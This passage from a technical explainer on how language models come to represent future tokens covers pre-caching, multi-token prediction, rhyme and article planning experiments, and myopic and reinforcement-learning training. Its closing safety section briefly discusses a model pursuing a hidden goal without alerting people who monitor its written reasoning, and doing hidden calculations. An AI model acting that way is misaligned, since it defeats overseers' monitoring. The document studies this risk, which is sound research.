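Next-token training works against the first step. At the start of training, the second layer attends equally to all columns, so the prediction is an average of everything the first layer has attended to. To make C more likely, the first layer should attend to positions where C might be. The token just before the final S is always the goal and never C, so the gradient reduces the first layer's attention to the preceding token.

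The second output head corrects this. It is trained to predict D, and in the simplified network it reads the first layer's output directly. Since D always comes just before the final S, the loss on this head trains the first layer to read the preceding token. The next-token loss can then train the second layer to do the search. Huang and colleagues prove that training these stages one after the other leads to the two-step solution.

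The column at D in "C D" also has to prepare by storing C, but the second head's loss doesn't train that column directly. In the proof, the first layer's attention depends only on the distance between two tokens, so once the last column learns to read the token before it, every other column does the same. This preparation comes from circuit sharing and needs no future gradient.

The proof assumes a simplified setting in which the goal is always next to the start, the second head bypasses the second layer, and each layer trains while the other stays fixed. Standard multi-token heads instead read the top of the network, so their gradient passes through all the layers. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five paths of five nodes, which suggests that the same mechanism can develop without these simplifications.

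They also tried two harder problems. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to variables so that a set of logical conditions all hold. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown. Accuracy can also improve without the model looking much further ahead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that accuracy on their longer paths rose while the look-ahead horizon, as measured by mutual information, changed little.

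### Summaries of a longer future

Predicting a few more tokens may not be enough when the useful information is further away. On graphs with two paths of length six or eight, Mahajan and colleagues found that adding one prediction head did not solve the task, and adding four still failed at length eight. A head for every future token would be impractical, so they trained a single extra head to predict a summary of the future tokens.

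The simpler summary lists which tokens will appear, without their order. It raised accuracy on the path task to 100% at both lengths. The column at the start now has to predict nodes along the whole correct path, some one step back from the goal and others several. Predicting the easier nodes can provide the intermediate problems that Frydenlund found missing from the original task.

A list of future tokens is less helpful if many of them are unrelated to the current one. Mahajan and colleagues tested this with sequences made of independent groups, in which several "children" come before their shared "parent". Knowing the parent in advance makes it easier to learn which children belong together, but the parents of other groups are irrelevant. The list sped up training only when there were few groups, while a learned summary did so for every number of groups they tried. The summary was the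 hidden state of a second language model that reads text from right to left, which mainly represents what is useful for the token that model is predicting.

Mahajan and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 250 billion and 1 trillion tokens respectively. They report that the learned summary improved scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks by up to 5% over next-token and multi-token training. All the methods used the same data, but the learned summary also required training the right-to-left model, so the comparison doesn't hold computation constant. The improvement shows that ordinary training at this scale fails to teach the model something useful, but we can't tell from it whether that was preparation for later columns.

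### Looking ahead before each answer

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combines an incentive to predict later tokens with extra computation. In its method, latent look-ahead, the network feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input several times before writing a token. Training optimizes each resulting hidden state to predict one of the upcoming tokens. These states can all attend to one another, including those to their right, so the network can revise its next token based on its predictions for later ones.

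Noci and colleagues compared a two-layer transformer trained this way with one trained on ordinary next-token prediction and one that received the same number of blank "pause" tokens before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Next-token | Pause tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
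| ProsQA (which node can be reached) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The maze result is weak because the improvement over next-token training amounts to about six mazes in a test set of about 200. The Sudoku results are more convincing. Extra layers did not produce the same improvement on the small puzzles, where an ordinary 32-layer transformer reached only 80%. Repeating the computation without rewarding the intermediate predictions helped, but less than the full method, so both the computation and the reward appear to matter.

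The method worked much less well on models already pretrained on ordinary text. Noci and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion on mathematics and logic problems. The results were mixed and overall no better than those of ordinary fine-tuning, and the models had difficulty learning to look ahead even though the training rewarded it directly. Noci and colleagues suggest introducing the method during pretraining instead, but they have not yet tested this.

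## When future information counts as a plan

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs explain why training put a feature into a hidden state, whereas the word "plan" describes what the feature does there. Researchers have to block or trace the gradient during training to study a feature's origin, but they can study its use in the finished model by changing the feature and seeing what the model writes instead.

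### A definition based on use

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning entirely by use. Suppose a model is about to write the token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. A feature at an earlier position is part of a plan for $y_m$ if it passes two tests:

1. The feature encodes the later token. When the model's output matrix turns the feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, $y_m$ is among the highest.
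2. The feature influences the text leading up to that token. When the researchers suppress it and let the model write again, $y_n$ changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ no longer appears.

If a feature encodes $y_m$ but has an effect only immediately before $y_m$ appears, they call this improvisation. They leave a case undecided if $y_m$ already occurs in the prompt, since the model might be reading it there, or if suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense.

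Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. The feature must cause the model to write the later word or concept ("forward planning") and also to write a context in which that word fits ("backward planning"). In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at "Texas", and removing that feature may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the feature probably doesn't help the model choose "is", and this is not backward planning.

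Under both definitions, a plan has to affect what the model writes before it reaches the planned word. This means the loss on those earlier words can train it. If $a$ is the value of the feature at position $i$, its effect on that column's own loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial a} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial a} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

This is generally nonzero whenever the feature changes the prediction of the next token. If the forecast improves that prediction, it lowers the immediate loss, so the network can learn it without any gradient from future losses. A plan therefore doesn't require pre-caching.

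Pre-caching isn't sufficient for a plan either. In the sine task, the stored sine is clearly pre-cached, because only later losses could have trained it. But it doesn't encode any particular later output, and it doesn't affect the network's outputs until a later column uses it.

The immediate loss can train a planning feature only if the feature's own column predicts one of the words that the plan affects. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B two programming tasks that differ in this respect. In one, the program had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. At the tab before the first line of code, features already promoted the word "sort", and suppressing them changed the next word from "digits" to "max", so the immediate loss could have trained these features.

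The other program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The model wrote the name of the list, then a comma, then a sorting rule containing the index 1. The earliest feature that promoted "1" was at the word "sorted", a few tokens before the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The gradient from the loss on the comma can reach the column at "sorted" only through attention, so it is part of the future gradient for this feature.

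The sorting example is less convincing as a plan. The feature is in the model's first layer, where it may mostly carry information about the word "sorted" itself, so suppressing it could disrupt the model's processing of the task without removing a goal. Nainani and colleagues also found features that passed both tests even though only one of the ten tokens they promoted most was related to the later text. Of 60 tasks the model solved, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified.

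### Rhyming couplets

Both definitions build on a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line was about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

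This is good evidence of a plan under either definition, but it's unclear how often the model plans. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed plans in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

The experiment also doesn't show what trained these features. All three sources of training signal are plausible:

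- **The immediate loss.** The column at the line break predicts the first word of the second line. Poets often choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a forecast of the rhyme can help with that prediction. In one poem, inserting "green" changed the first word from "Illuminating" to "Upon".
- **Later losses.** Most of the words that depend on the rhyme come later in the line. The losses on "like" and "rabbit" can reach the line break only through attention, so their contribution would be pre-caching.
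- **Circuit sharing.** According to Hanna and Ameisen, such features seem to represent the word in general, whether or not the model is planning to write it. The weights may therefore have learned to compute them at other positions.

Later losses probably contributed a lot, because most of the benefit comes after the first word. To test this, researchers would have to trace the gradient for these features, or train a comparable model without the future gradient and check whether the features still appear at the line break.

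A model can also rhyme without a plan. Given the same first line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no features that passed both of their tests. The features that promoted "habit" made a difference only at the last word, where cues about its sound combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that limited planning is enough to get the next line's rhyme and rhythm right, and that fairly simple poetry programs have done so.

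Ma and Rui found that probes could predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, they compared pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the hidden state at one position from one run into the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the word from the run they had copied from.

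In Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the last word of the first line worked in the early layers but became much less effective around layer 30. Copying the state at the line break began to work at about the same depth and switched the model to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. Most of this effect came from five attention heads that carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried, the rhyme switched 57% of the time.

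Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but copying the state there had almost no effect at any layer. These models kept using the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that the information at the line break may be only a side effect of attending strongly to that word. If later columns don't use it, neither pre-caching nor breadcrumbs describes it well, because both concern information that is useful later.

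The result for Gemma-3-27B fits pre-caching better. Knowing the sound of a rhyme usually helps little in predicting the first word of the next line, so the model probably learned to copy the sound to the line break more from later losses than from the loss at the line break itself. But Ma and Rui did not examine the training signal. They also scored only the final rhyme, and in the examples they list, the second line starts with the same few words before and after the change. The line break may therefore store a sound for later columns without influencing the words before the rhyme. The main test used only five pairs of lines, and Ma and Rui acknowledge that the state might affect the rhyme only when someone inserts it artificially.

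Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the earlier words adapt to the rhyme, using Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for that line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The largest model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas it normally rhymes correctly about 60% of the time. The features therefore influenced the final word, which counts as forward planning.

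They then removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under the intervention, and had the model complete both while still steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written under the intervention did not suit the new rhyme any better. This suggests little backward planning. The models seemed to write most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of that line, attention retrieved the rhyme from the end of the first line.

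In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word that became active shortly before the model wrote it. When they strengthened these features in unrelated stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word, such as "in the night", which would be a plan only a few words long. The effect depended heavily on how much they strengthened the feature.

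### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Forecasting the next noun has an immediate benefit when a model has to choose between "a" and "an". Suppose a text continues with "an accountant". Without information about the coming noun, the model might give "an" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. If it already represents "accountant" as likely, it might give "an" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The whole reduction of 1.5 is at the position that predicts the article, so myopic training would reward the forecast just as ordinary training does.

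*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* provides evidence that models use such a forecast. The researchers first found a direction that separates the token vectors of words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. It correctly classified nearly all the words whose spelling is misleading, such as "hour" and "university". Using the probe that predicted the coming word, they then worked out the corresponding direction $s$ in the hidden state $h$ at the position that predicts the article. Finally, they replaced the state's component along $s$ with the average value $\mu$ for the other article:

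$$h' = h - (h \cdot s)\,s + \mu s .$$

At the most effective layer, this switched the preferred article of three small models in roughly 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The sound of a word the model has not yet written can therefore determine the article before it. But the researchers did not check whether the noun also changed, so the experiment covers only part of Nainani and colleagues' definition.

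Hanna and Ameisen tested features for whole words. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B already had active features for "accountant" at the word "is". Across many such prompts, setting the features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct. Where the model had wrongly predicted "a", making the features five times as strong made "an" much more likely. The interventions hardly affected prompts where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and the model predicts it by default.

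The "accountant" features promote "an" largely through other features that select the article. They could instead have promoted "an" directly, simply because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for the noun while freezing all the others, and most of the effect on "an" disappeared.

The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word and write "an" as its first part. Hanna and Ameisen consider this unlikely because they found similar features in prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the correct verb depends on the number that follows. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but still tended to write "there are 1 dog". A model can therefore compute a later word without using it to choose the word before.

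Taken literally, Nainani and colleagues' definition requires a token between the article and the noun to change, but there are no tokens between them. They say their criteria apply even when the planned token comes directly after the current one, so they presumably mean to drop that condition here. The "accountant" features then count as a plan that extends only one word beyond the article.

The immediate loss on the article is enough to explain such a plan, but the loss on the noun may also have contributed. Comparing how well ordinary and myopic networks learn to choose the article would show whether later losses make any difference.

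### Comparing origin and use

The table compares what is known about the origin and use of each feature.

| Case | Origin | Known use | Is it a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sine | Later losses, confirmed by myopic training | Later columns add it to other sines | No |
| Rhyme word in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Untested; later losses probably contributed | Changes the rhyme and the words before it | Yes |
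| Rhyme at the line break in Gemma-3-27B | Untested; later losses are likely | Changes the rhyme | Unclear, because the earlier words were not scored |
| Rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Untested; may be a side effect of attention | Almost no effect on the rhyme | No evidence of one |
| Coming noun before "a" or "an" | Untested; the immediate loss is sufficient | Changes the article | Yes, if no words are needed in between |

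Researchers have established the origin of the future information only for the sine, which isn't a plan. For the two most convincing plans, they have tested whether the model uses this information, but not how it originated.

Wu and colleagues connect the two questions more closely. They treat breadcrumbs as the alternative to deliberate preparation, so evidence for breadcrumbs is a reason not to say that a model thinks ahead. This makes sense for much of the look-ahead in ordinary text. Rofin and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 suggest that short-range look-ahead comes mostly from features that help with the next token, and a feature can make a later word predictable without guiding the text toward it. But the reason not to call such a feature a plan is that it doesn't guide the text, not that the immediate loss trained it. The immediate loss could also have trained the "accountant" features,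 which do influence an earlier word.

Wu and colleagues also describe larger models that pre-cache as "planning for the future" in a way that small models cannot. Pre-caching does resemble planning, because the network computes something now that will be useful only later, possibly making its current prediction worse. But "preparation" is the more accurate word, because preparation doesn't require a goal. A network that tracks every disc in Othello is prepared for many possible moves without having chosen any of them.

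Hanna and Ameisen argue that only causal evidence can support a claim of planning. They give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, although the task needs no plan. Their approach also lets researchers test a finished model without retraining it. Two identical networks behave the same way whatever their histories, so it makes sense to define a plan by what the network does.

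A causal test that intervenes strongly can put the network into a state that would never occur normally, so the effects may not reflect ordinary behaviour. A test that searches for features promoting a particular word could also miss a plan for the structure of an argument or a program. A feature's origin still matters. For example, if the immediate loss is enough to train a kind of plan, myopic training won't prevent it.

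### What myopic training would make safer

A model that can plan without writing anything down might also be able to pursue a hidden goal without alerting people who monitor its written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen give this as a reason to study planning, although they found little complex planning in Qwen-3. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer and easier to interpret. In their multiplication experiments, myopic networks gained nothing from extra filler tokens, so such networks may be less able to do hidden calculations while writing unrelated text.

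How much protection this offers depends on the kind of myopia. The Alignment Forum post that gave the Eiffel Tower example distinguishes three kinds:

- **Cognitive myopia** means that a model doesn't think about the future at all.
- **Value myopia** means that it cares only about its present prediction and gives no weight to the accuracy of later ones.
- **Consequence-blindness** means that it chooses its output without regard to the effects of that output.

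The next table shows whether each kind of training rewards the behaviour that these forms of myopia would exclude. The last column refers to reinforcement learning that scores complete answers.

| Does training reward the model for... | Ordinary pre-training | Myopic pre-training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| thinking about later text? | Yes, if it helps now or later | Yes, if it helps now | Yes |
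| improving later predictions or results? | Yes | No | Yes |
| choosing tokens for their effects? | No | No | Yes |

Myopic pre-training changes a yes to a no only in the second row. It removes the reward for preparing information for later columns, including thinking about later text when this helps only with later tokens. But the model can still learn to think ahead when this helps with the current token, as when choosing between "a" and "an".

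Ordinary pre-training is already consequence-blind as long as the model didn't write the training text, but this doesn't guarantee harmless output. A model that accurately predicts what an ambitious person would write may produce a plan for gaining power, even if training never rewarded the model for gaining power. According to the forum post, a myopic training objective also doesn't ensure a myopic model. Training selects for good predictions, and some prediction problems may be hard to solve well without computations that look further ahead.

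The protection may also reduce performance more as models grow. The post describes informal experiments with four ordinary and four myopic transformers, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training hardly affected the smallest model's performance, but the loss grew with model size. The post doesn't include the figures, so this is weak evidence, although it agrees with the trend Wu and colleagues found in Pythia. If the trend continues, developers would have the least reason to use myopic training in their most capable models, where hidden planning would be most concerning.

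### Reinforcement learning on complete answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, and the training program rewards it according to the result. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the answer and $R(y)$ its reward, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Training tries to increase the average reward $J(\theta)$, which is the sum of $p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$ over all possible answers. Since the gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$,

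$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[ R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \right].$$

The policy gradient multiplies each token's term by the reward for the entire answer. So if an early token makes a good result more likely, training makes that token more likely, even if the benefit appears hundreds of tokens later.

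Now suppose that the training program also stops the gradient wherever one column reads another. Let $\theta_t$ be the copy of the weights that the column choosing $y_t$ uses. The remaining gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[ R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta_t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \right].$$

The cut removes the training signal that runs from the choice of $y_t$ back into earlier columns, but it leaves the reward $R(y)$ in place. The reward reaches the column that chose $y_t$ without passing through attention, so the later result can still train that column.

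For example, suppose a model starts its answer with either A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. Starting with A leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, and starting with B does so 30% of the time. The average reward is $0.9\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A. Its derivative with respect to the score that the network gives to A, before softmax, is

$$p(1-p)(0.9 - 0.3) = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.15 .$$

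Training therefore raises the score of A because of what happens afterwards. In next-token training on text where A and B were equally common, the corresponding derivative would be zero because the probability of 0.5 would already be correct, regardless of which beginning led to better answers.

Cutting the gradient through attention would still stop training from rewarding earlier columns for preparing information that helps a later column choose its token. Even so, a column could learn to recognise which choice is likely to lead to a good result. The gradient for a feature that does this is direct in Rofin and colleagues' terms, even though the benefit comes later. So in reinforcement learning, a direct gradient no longer means that a feature serves only the present prediction.

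Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan. In pre-training, if a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, so it has to continue from the wrong article. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it.

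Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The original model solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it planned. They also found signs of planning in the original model, and concluded that tuning refines this ability rather than creating it. The comparison is limited because they selected only tasks the tuned model could solve, which guaranteed that model a perfect score. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other tuning.

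None of these studies measures the myopia gap of a model trained by reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues' definition compares next-token losses, so it would need a version that compares rewards. Researchers could train the same model with and without the gradient through attention and compare the average rewards. The difference would show how much the model gains from training earlier columns to prepare for later tokens. But it would not measure how much the model chooses its words for their consequences, because both versions would learn to do that.
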